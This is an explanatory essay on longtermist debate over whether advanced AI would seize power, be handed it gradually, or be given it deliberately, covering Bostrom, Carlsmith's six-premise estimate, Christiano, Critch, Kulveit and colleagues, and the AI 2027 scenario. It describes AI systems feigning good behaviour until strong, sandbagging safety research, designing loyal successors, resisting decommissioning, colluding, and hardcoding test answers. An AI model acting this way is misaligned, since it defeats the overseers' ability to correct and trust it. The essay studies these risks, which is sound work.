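# Whether advanced AI will seize power or be handed it gradually: the disagreement among longtermists

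## What the disagreement is about

Longtermism is the view that people should give great weight to how their present actions affect the far future. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) put it a little more strongly in *Essays on Longtermism*, writing that "positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority". The far future here means thousands or even millions of years from now, whereas long-range planning about climate or poverty usually looks ahead a few decades, perhaps a century. Many longtermists worry that advanced artificial intelligence could permanently end humanity's ability to steer that future.

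Longtermists disagree about how advanced AI would gain power. Some expect AI systems to seize it. Others expect people and institutions to hand it over gradually because the systems do the work better, without any AI plotting to take it. A third group thinks it could be right to deliberately hand the most important decisions to suitable AI systems. The remedies also differ, since preventing a seizure means catching systems that conceal their aims, while preventing a gradual handover means keeping institutions such as parliaments in charge of systems that obey every instruction.

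### Why losing influence can count as a catastrophe

Existential catastrophe usually means more than human extinction, the most obvious definition. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that definition too narrow because analysts also worry about outcomes roughly as bad in which people survive, such as a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. The usual definitions therefore refer to potential. Nick Bostrom's covers both the early end of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, includes a world with civilisation intact "but locked into a terrible form".

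A permanent loss of human influence can fit that last description even if nobody dies. For example, people might go on living in comfort while AI systems with other aims decide what happens to everything else. Longtermists add up value across the whole future, so a future permanently steered toward the wrong aims could lose nearly as much value as extinction would. The loss doesn't have to be strictly irreversible, either. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with about a one per cent chance of falling, and still counts it as an existential catastrophe because it makes very good futures much less likely and very bad ones much more likely.

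None of this implies that human rule is valuable in itself. Greaves says that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. *Are existential risks just about humanity* says that Ord's "humanity" also includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. So a longtermist who thinks human disempowerment would be terrible needs a further premise, usually that the AI systems in charge would make poor use of the future. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that the successors might have no conscious experience, or that fierce competition among digital agents might strip the future of most of its value. People who reject the premise, at least for some AI systems, have much less reason to fear a handover.

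### Three questions behind "loss of control"

Policy documents usually discuss all this under the broad term "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no agreement among existing definitions, and they left human disempowerment out of their own scheme because it was too uncertain. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes AI systems that undermine control measures, people who cede control passively, deliberate decisions to release highly autonomous systems, and a slow growth of AI influence over the economy, culture and government. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) extends the idea further, to cases where humans lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance because long reliance on AI has weakened their skill at making decisions.

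The disagreement involves at least three questions. Does any AI system seek power, in the sense of trying to gain resources, influence or freedom from correction beyond what people gave it? How fast does power shift to AI? And do the people affected give informed consent?

Imagine a government whose ministers begin to use AI advisers. The advisers do a good job of drafting budgets, forecasting the effects of new laws and preparing negotiating positions.

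In one version, some of the advisers have aims that nobody intended or has noticed. They give excellent advice for three years because it earns them access to the tax system, military logistics and the data centres they run on. When the ministers try to replace them, the order has no effect. This is a takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power against the will of the people who run them. It might take days or years.

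Now suppose the advisers want nothing for themselves and are aligned, in the ordinary sense that they try to do what their developer or user wants. The governing party wins elections with their help, so its rivals adopt them too. 80,000 Hours describes a similar course of events, in which officials eventually realise that they no longer understand the systems running key services well enough to change them. Meanwhile the advisers pursue poll ratings and growth figures, which gradually stop tracking what citizens need. Nobody approved this outcome, although somebody approved each step that led to it. This process is called gradual disempowerment, a name from a paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors.

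In the third version, parliament openly debates whether to let AI systems settle the most important questions of state. Members examine the evidence about the advisers, accept that they may not be able to reverse the decision, and vote in favour. This deliberate handover can be as quick as a single vote or as slow as a programme spread over decades.

The advisers in the second telling are aligned with their ministers, which is a much weaker condition than serving the public. People also use "aligned" for a system that shares humanity's values, or one that would be safe to put in charge.

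Mixed cases are easy to construct and probably more realistic than the pure ones. A government might delegate to harmless advisers for ten years, then install a new model with hidden aims that inherits all the access its predecessors had earned. Slow delegation would then end in a sudden seizure. Alternatively, advisers that seek power might persuade parliament to vote for the handover. This would look like a deliberate handover but would be a takeover, because the members did not know what they were agreeing to. Consent can also come from too few people. A cabinet might hand over power that the public never agreed to give up, or it might use obedient advisers to entrench itself, which would concentrate power in a small group of humans. Speed is therefore a poor guide to which route a country is on. An observer would learn more from whether any AI seeks power and what the humans knew when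 they agreed.

### When AI power would mean human powerlessness

Even if AI systems gained enormous power, humans would not necessarily lose theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), Adam Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power, and examines the neglected question of what would happen to people as a result.

The disagreement depends heavily on what "power" means. In the literature on takeover, it means roughly anything, such as money, land or computing technology, that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal. Bales classes this as power-to, a capacity to get things done. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they would not otherwise do. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other is worse off by definition. A gain in power-to need not make anyone worse off. A researcher who cures cancer, for example,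 may grow rich while everyone else becomes healthier and more capable. AI empowerment is in the first place a gain in power-to, so the quick argument that AI's gain is humanity's loss starts with power-to and ends with power-over.

Human disempowerment also comes in several forms. Bales distinguishes domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Ministers whom the advisers can coerce are dominated, and citizens who cannot get food or shelter because AI systems have taken the land and the energy are incapacitated. A country could avoid both and still be disenfranchised if its people lived well but the advisers decided its future. In Bales's largest-scale example, humans keep most of Earth while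 AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment. For a longtermist it is close to the central case, because humans would not control most of the future.

Bales then repairs the argument by suggesting that AI systems might acquire power over people either to use their labour or to stop them interfering. This requires the systems' abilities to fall within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where they are strong enough to overpower humans but not so strong that human labour is worthless to them and human resistance harmless. The argument also works best if AI systems would gain more from force than from trade, which is far from certain. Nations often do better by trading than by fighting, and humans under attack could strike back with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

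The other repair is to drop coercion and argue that AI systems might simply take resources that people need, or make the world less hospitable to them. This argument needs no Goldilocks zone, because it applies even if humans are neither useful nor dangerous. It depends instead on the scope of the systems' goals. A stock-trading system that only has to judge one trade within the next minute has little use for the planet's resources, but one that aims to make money without limit, over any span of time and by any means, might have a great deal.

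The argument rests on the empirical claims that some systems will have goals of this broad kind, that power will serve those goals, and that people will lack the control over the systems needed to protect human flourishing. Another claim is that the systems will be able to win, which Bales says would be easier if they were better than humans at relevant tasks, if they outnumbered humans, or if humans voluntarily handed them substantial power. Radical disempowerment could occur even if some of these claims were false, and would not be guaranteed even if all were true. Bales finds the case relatively strong given the assumptions of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk. But in 2024 Bales judged the arguments for those assumptions speculative, called the matter unsettled, and leaned towards scepticism.

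The case for takeover already includes voluntary delegation, so evidence that people are handing work and authority to AI does not by itself favour one route over the other. Bales's paper also sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals could together crowd humans out, even if none could do so alone. Gradual disempowerment works in much this way, so the paper's finding that radical disempowerment is most plausible if AI systems have extreme goals applies to takeover but has little bearing on the slower route.

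### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

Consent is harder to establish than the parliamentary vote suggests, because people can give up different things at different times. In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, distinguished trust-handoff from decision-handoff in *Types of Handoff to AIs*. Trust-handoff is the point when AI systems could take over if they tried, so safety depends on their not trying. Decision-handoff is the point when AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if a human still formally approves them.

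Kokotajlo illustrates decision-handoff with a child king who leaves the kingdom to a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, ban a new religion or reform its taxes should study the Vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's. The same test applies to the government with AI advisers. If the best way to predict next year's budget is to find out what the advisers favour, the decision-handoff has happened, regardless of who signs the budget. A commenter on the post thought this might happen even earlier, since a president who makes every decision personally, but based on briefings written by an AI, has perhaps handed off the decisions without appearing to.

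Either handoff can occur without the other, at least in principle. Kokotajlo finds it hard to picture AI systems making all the important decisions under controls tight enough to prevent a takeover, so he expects decision-handoff to come after trust-handoff, possibly much later. During the gap, ministers would still be arguing and issuing orders, and their AI advisers would still be obeying them, although the advisers could already have taken over. From the outside, this period might look the same whether a slow takeover was under way or everything was fine.

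Handing off trust and handing off decisions also require different evidence. A charity's board may be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or resist dismissal, and still reject the candidate for having different values or being too willing to take risks. Similarly, AI advisers that will never seize power may be bad choices to run a country. Kokotajlo says he is not confident, but he expects the people in charge of AI programmes to hand off trust too early, while the danger is high, and decisions too late, after human approval has become mostly a delay.

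The sharpest objection came from a commenter, Onni, who argued that if all the employees of companies and governments acted together, they could expropriate the shareholders. Shareholders therefore already depend on workers not trying this, yet it would be odd to say that they have handed trust off to the working class. Onni objected partly to the word "trust" and partly to the lack of a definition of where trust-handoff begins. Without one, nobody can show that a prediction of trust-handoff was wrong, and two people who seem to disagree about whether it is inevitable may not actually disagree. Onni would rather measure how much oversight there is, how well people have designed the checks and balances, and how far power is concentrated in one AI rather than spread among many competing ones.

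Kokotajlo liked the analogy, said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own proposal, and asked for better terms. He agreed that it would be nice if the concepts were easier to measure, but did not accept that they were unfalsifiable. His response seems about right. The objection seriously weakens trust-handoff as a date on a timeline, but has less force against trust-handoff as a matter of degree, which is how Kokotajlo says he means it. His post already separates trusting one particular system from trusting many that would all have to collude, and an easy takeover from a barely possible one. Shareholders can feel secure because millions of workers with different interests would find it very hard to act as one. Whether a government can feel secure depends on how many separate AI systems would have to conspire against it, and how easily they could.

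### Who stands where

Bostrom and Yudkowsky are the best-known proponents of the takeover view. They picture AI systems that are far more capable than humans, with broad goals and no natural point at which they would stop seeking power. Kulveit and co-authors make the main case for gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours thinks this problem is important enough that more people should work on it, but is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are.

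The clearest argument for deliberate handover comes from an essay that the research organisation Forethought published in June 2026. It favours handing over to philosophically reflective AI systems, arguing that they would be more likely to get important moral questions right. In response to the objection that this would disenfranchise humans, the essay argues that the default course would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously.

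Kokotajlo does not fit neatly into one camp. *AI 2027* ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes his team's alternative, a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. But in a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its writers said that by the plan's late stages "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs", and conceded that making AI systems philosophically competent enough for this may be very difficult.

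## The argument that AI systems will seize power

The best-known case for expecting a takeover is in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a blunter case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both arguments have roughly the same four steps.

The first claim is that developers will end up with systems whose goals they did not intend. Bostrom starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, illustrates the idea with a program built to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent makes it better at losing and does not lead it to try to win. But the thesis is only about what is possible, and Carlsmith notes that intelligence and particular goals might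 still tend to go together in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares try to close that gap by looking at how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern system until it behaves well in training. They don't write its goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. The book compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners.

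Present-day systems provide some evidence for this step. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes how they routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program or playing down problems with their work. Redwood considers this misalignment still somewhat incoherent. The argument also requires AI systems to have goals on a much larger scale than getting a high score on the current task.

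The next premise is that power helps with almost any goal, a claim philosophers call instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists things that agents with very different final goals would want as means to those goals, including staying switched on, keeping their present goals and gaining resources. A system that makes paperclips and a system that proves theorems could both do more with more computers. Some researchers have tried to prove the claim mathematically, but Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. Even without a proof, the claim seems plausible for the large, open-ended goals that Bales described, but much less plausible for narrow ones.

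A system with unintended goals and some understanding of its situation would have a reason to behave well while it is weak, because people could still retrain it or switch it off. It would do better to cooperate until it was strong enough to resist them. Bostrom calls the change of behaviour at that point a treacherous turn. If this is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, because a safe system and a patient dangerous one would both pass. The argument is also hard to test, since its supporters can explain good behaviour about as easily as bad.

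The last step is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. Bostrom thinks a machine might gain one quickly, partly because of its hardware. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip runs at about two billion cycles a second. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that everyone would die, even if the system hated no one, because it would have other uses for the planet's matter and energy and would have reason to stop humans from building a competitor.

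### Carlsmith's six premises

A reader who finds each step plausible still doesn't know how likely the whole chain is. In his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or political strategy.

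| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
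| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The product is 5.1 per cent, which Carlsmith rounds to 5. Higher probabilities for the third and fifth premises could raise it the most. Setting either to 100 per cent would bring the product to nearly 13 per cent, and setting both to 80 per cent would bring it to just over 20.

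Carlsmith gives the third premise only forty per cent, even though he expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. The premise concerns the easier task of building one that won't seek power in the circumstances it actually meets, and developers can restrict a system's abilities and surroundings as well as shape its goals. Carlsmith is also unsure how often an unsafe system would look good enough to deploy, since ordinary testing should catch many faults and pretending to be safe is a fairly specific behaviour. On the fifth premise, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the loss of all human power.

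Progress since 2021 has made the first two premises look much more likely to be true. Treating both as certain, while keeping Carlsmith's probabilities for the other four, gives an estimate of roughly 10 per cent. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022, but his note gives only the new total, not the premises behind the change.

These figures are very uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, his estimate ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. Using many premises can also make the total too low, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. He checked for this with a three-premise version, which again came to about 5 per cent, but he was so used to thinking in six premises that he doubted the check did much. A takeover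 could also happen even if some of the premises were false, so he was inclined to add a percentage point or two. He also worried that he had discussed the subject mostly with people who already feared AI. The exercise is more useful for locating disagreements than for settling on a number, because two people whose totals are 1 and 30 per cent can see which premises they disagree about.

### Many systems and one breakdown

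Carlsmith's argument does not require a single AI to dominate the world, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already described how a takeover might happen without one. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) wrote that the stereotype of one malicious system taking its creators by surprise was probably wrong. The first part of his essay is about institutions that pursue whatever is easiest to measure. The second is about takeover, starting from how machine learning selects for behaviour.

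Training searches through a huge number of possible ways of behaving and keeps the ones that score well. Once the search reaches systems that understand the world in detail, some of them may want influence for its own sake. These would score well, because doing what the trainers reward is a good way to gain influence. So the trainers can't use the score alone to tell them apart from systems that simply want to do the job.

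Christiano admitted that he did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. It might happen often, because a wide variety of goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes successful systems a little at a time, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Overall, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

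Power-seeking could be very hard to get rid of. If a company gives more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best strategy for any system that seeks responsibility. Human inspectors would eventually need automated help to keep up, and the automated inspectors would be trained in much the same way as the systems they inspect.

For a long time the results might look good. The systems would earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice. Occasionally one would fail badly. An automated company might steal the money it manages, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources when officials try to decommission it. People would deal with each incident and go on automating, until they depended on so many systems that they could not recover if a large number failed together.

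An influence-seeking system may reach a point where it gains more from a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack to trigger the breakdown. A few systems go wrong in response to the shock, which makes the world less like the one the other systems were trained for, so more of them fail. Frightened people make things worse. Afterwards, unlike after an ordinary disaster, powerful influence-seeking systems remain, and people probably can't remove them. In a quieter version, military leaders issue an order and find that nobody carries it out.

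This scenario does not require one AI to be far ahead of the others, or a sudden jump in ability. The systems may not even need a shared plan, since each could respond separately to the same opportunity. For years the process could look like gradual disempowerment, except that some of the systems would be trying to gain influence.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

If AI improved fast enough, Christiano expected the same problems to arise inside a single laboratory, before its systems had spread through the economy. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe such a scenario almost month by month in *AI 2027*, the most detailed recent account of a takeover. They prepared for it by running about 25 tabletop exercises and getting comments from more than 100 people. The dates below come from the scenario.

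OpenBrain, a fictional American company, focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. By March 2027 it has Agent-3, a superhuman programmer, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Research gets only about four times faster, because programming is not the only bottleneck. In September the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. It runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each copy does about a year's worth of human thinking every week.

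Agent-4 develops the wrong goals because its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but the trainers can check honesty only in a few narrow areas, so elsewhere they reward whatever looks honest. Agent-3 had already learned to produce work that looked good, without plotting against anyone. Under heavier training, the Agent-4 copies come to want, as a group, to continue their research, gain influence and avoid losing power. They have no reason to escape, because OpenBrain is about to let them design the next system, Agent-5, which they plan to make loyal to Agent-4. Meanwhile, they do most of their work as instructed but quietly underperform on the small part of safety research that might expose them.

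OpenBrain finds evidence against Agent-4, all of it circumstantial. Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when random noise disturbs its workings, which suggests it had been holding back. Probes that read its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. However, the probes are prone to false alarms, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. After a leak to the press in October, a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using Agent-4.

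In the ending that follows this vote, Agent-5 gains power mainly through excellent advice and ordinary lobbying. It might be able to launch a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down, so it waits. Through 2028, officials continue to approve decisions, but they almost always accept what Agent-5 recommends. The American and Chinese systems later negotiate a joint successor, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

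*Types of Handoff to AIs* places the trust-handoff in this ending around September 2027, when Agent-4 is helping to run its own network security and designing its successor. For at least several months afterwards, chief executives and politicians argue about what to do and issue orders, and the systems obey. But humans have not yet lost in September. The scenario describes December as probably the last month in which they had any plausible chance of keeping control, and in its other ending, OpenBrain starts from the same position and shuts Agent-4 down.

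The dates in *AI 2027* were never firm predictions. When it was published, its forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimated that, by mid-2026, events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. That is a good result for the technical forecasts, but it is much weaker evidence about Agent-4's motives, which the forecasters call "best-guess speculation". A detailed story also tends to seem more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail is another thing that could turn out differently.

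### If progress is gradual

A common objection is that takeover stories assume a sudden jump in ability, whereas AI improves through many smaller steps that give people time to adapt. Carlsmith replies that the word "take-off" covers several ideas. Progress might be fast, break with past trends, leave one group far ahead, or come from AI systems that improve AI. Some of these could happen without the others. For instance, ability could rise quickly while following existing trends and while many companies kept level with one another. Carlsmith thinks that each of the four could affect the danger, but that serious risk requires none of them.

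Gradual progress can also be quick by the standards of government. In 2021 Christiano said on the AI safety podcast AXRP that he expected one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He guessed that Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking only a month. Christiano reasons that the cost of running a given AI system halves roughly every year. This matters little while AI does few jobs, but once AI can replace researchers and other workers, halving its cost is a bit like doubling the workforce.

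If AI progress takes five years rather than a month, there is time for a new law, perhaps even a treaty, and one laboratory is less likely to take everyone else by surprise. Gradual progress is a weaker defence against a breakdown of many AI systems, because that risk grows over years of dependence on them. Christiano asked Filan to picture ten billion humans alongside a hundred billion AI systems that behave like bad employees. In that scenario, people who wanted to take the work back would have nobody comparably efficient to give it to, and the systems could stop them.

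### If AI systems compete

*AI 2027* gave OpenBrain a clear lead in the United States. By early 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for first place, so the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, wrote another scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two rivals are only a month behind the leader. Such competition might protect people, because rival systems could expose one another and the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a general collapse. Carlsmith accepts part of this argument, since the success of a system's attempt to gain power depends on the opposition as well as its own ability, and by then the opposition would have advanced AI too.

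Still, a balance among AI systems could leave humans with no power. Carlsmith observes that no single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees are powerless. He considers the human position tenuous if nearly all of the most capable systems seek power and if those systems drive most scientific and economic growth. The first condition seems to me harder to meet, but it could hold if companies trained their systems in similar ways and gave them all the same fault. The objection would be much more convincing if several of the strongest systems served their users. Even then, safe systems might cost more or do less than risky ones, which would leave the careful companies weaker.

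AI systems with different aims could also make deals with each other. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems do better by building a successor that serves them both than by fighting over the world or helping humans. AI systems could also break away from human control at around the same time without conspiring, much as many military commanders broke away during China's Warlord Era in the early twentieth century without any strong agreement among themselves.

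### If early failures give warning

Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual and AI systems develop dangerous goals, people should notice well before the result is catastrophic. They would then presumably stop building systems that kept failing in the same way. Carlsmith calls such failures warning shots, and they are one reason he left a 35 per cent chance that his fourth premise is false. There are encouraging precedents for such restraint, since several countries cut back nuclear power after accidents, and people have so far held off from cloning humans.

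But people can notice a problem without solving it. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems should be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, so incidents could become rarer while the goals behind them stayed the same. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

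Some people would go ahead despite the warnings. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay high-level attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. The six-to-four vote in *AI 2027* illustrates the same problem, except that the pressure to continue comes from a competitor two months behind rather than from an oil industry. The argument that people would ignore warnings is probably the best reply to Garfinkel, because it works even if AI systems are poor at hiding their faults. The cheating that Redwood describes is already public, and companies still sell the systems that do it.

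A warning might also come so late that stopping the system would do more damage than people would accept. Carlsmith imagines a system that has made so many copies of itself that removing them would mean shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. People might reasonably decide to share power with it instead, but if its goals were long-term, it would still have a reason to take more power.

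## The argument that people will hand over power step by step

The argument for gradual disempowerment does not require AI systems that seek power, and its strongest version also assumes that AI systems do what their owners ask. Researchers developed it between about 2019 and 2025, and the early versions depended more on AI being faulty than the later ones do.

### Goals that are easy to measure

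In *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a slower failure before he turns to systems that seek influence. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which ones work and send more of those. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and growing richer on paper is easier than gaining real control over resources.

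Institutions already lean towards what they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to make this worse, because it selects for whatever scores well. People who think and argue about the future they want now have a strong influence on where society goes. Their reasoning would count for less as machine learning got better at hitting measurable targets through trial and error.

For a while the targets would serve people well enough. Profit is a decent sign that a company gives its customers something they want, until the easiest way to raise profit is to manipulate the customers and capture the regulator. A police force that aims to make the public feel safe might hide its failures and suppress complaints. People would notice some of this and choose better targets. But as the economy grew more complicated, choosing targets would become too hard for unaided humans, and they would hand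 that job to trial and error as well.

Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people would vaguely sense the problem and support reforms that mostly failed to address its cause. Educated opinion would stay divided, partly because people really would be getting richer. A state that held back on AI would fall behind economically and militarily.

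He offered this as a picture of what happens if developers fail to build AI systems that try to do what people want, so the manipulative systems in it are at least partly faulty products. One commenter also thought the essay misled readers into imagining a peaceful decline, because systems that chased the wrong targets would eventually control or build armies and could then take what they wanted. If the commenter is right, the slow failure is mostly an early stage of takeover.

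### Firms that nobody steers

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch put competition between firms at the centre of the argument. In his main story, managers buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, then discover that it can also manage their staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated firms in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, and within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

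These firms find ordinary banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves governments without the records they would need for an audit. Goods become so cheap that nobody can persuade a court that consumers have suffered. Even board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time the public is sure that the firms aren't serving people, it depends on them for basic needs and can't stop them. The firms gradually use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

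Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time because the pressure to produce more at lower cost remains. In one variant, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms are doing. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and the strict countries either follow or lose importance. By then a shutdown would mean civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

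Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives even if different people take the lead and somebody wanders off and comes back. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one member out of it. Similarly, repairing one company's AI might be harder and achieve less than easing competition among the companies, although Critch thinks both are probably necessary.

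Competition explains very well why the firms in these stories would automate, but not why the automated firms would stop serving anyone, unless their AI is faulty or their owners somehow lose control of firms that still obey orders. Critch's firms loosely aim to maximise production, but their true objectives are whatever their training happened to produce. It is hard to see why a firm that really served its shareholders would use up the oxygen they breathe.

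### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, thinks that harms AI already causes or soon could, such as disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, could add up to an existential catastrophe. Researchers who study these harms and those who study extinction usually treat their subjects as separate.

She calls the usual view the decisive hypothesis, in which a single abrupt event, typically caused by one superintelligent system, ends humanity or ruins its prospects. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. These disruptions come from many AI systems, each affecting only part of society, and the different harms make one another worse.

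Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake video and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals can attack infrastructure through networks of household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments can't organise a response because they no longer trust each other and their citizens no longer trust them, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

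Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but she replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most of those economies and supply chains recovered. She also leaves open where the critical threshold lies, so no one can yet use the hypothesis to judge how close a society is to collapse.

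Unlike gradual disempowerment, her scenario ends with society breaking down, without humans having handed their power to anything. In both accounts, no single AI system has to be dangerous by itself.

### Why institutions serve people at all

In January 2025, six researchers offered a reason why owners and citizens might lose control of institutions whose AI still obeyed orders. A shorter version appeared that July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, where Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, presented it as a position paper. Their co-authors were Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. The argument consists of six claims:

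1. Large systems such as the economy and the state mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them that way. People act on them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend on people less, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
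4. The systems already reward some behaviour that is bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can worsen the problems in others.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, humans will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

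The second claim matters most. A democratic government looks after its citizens partly because they vote, but also because it needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. That gives it a reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content even when no election is near. Similarly, a company that treats its workers badly enough will lose them. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment, where an institution is "aligned" if it broadly gives people what they want. They think its importance is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

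Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in January 2026 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. He said he would not be very scared of a machine government that still needed humans for important work, but would be much more scared of a human government that didn't need him for anything.

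The same dependence protects governments from coups. Plotters today have to persuade many commanders and troops, and if somebody claims on the radio to be the new president, people can call soldiers they know to check. If the army consists of robots, the few people with administrator access may hold power.

Retired people are a difficult case for the argument. They do little paid work, yet many governments treat them well, surely in large part because they vote. This suggests that elections can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But those governments still depend on the pensioners' children, and on workers who expect to retire one day. A population in which almost nobody's labour is needed would be new, and even states funded mainly by oil revenue are only a partial precedent.

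The argument therefore depends heavily on whether elections, courts and property rights would keep working once the state no longer needed its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think these would weaken too. This is the least certain step in the argument, and it rests on their predictions about the economy, culture and the state.

### The economy

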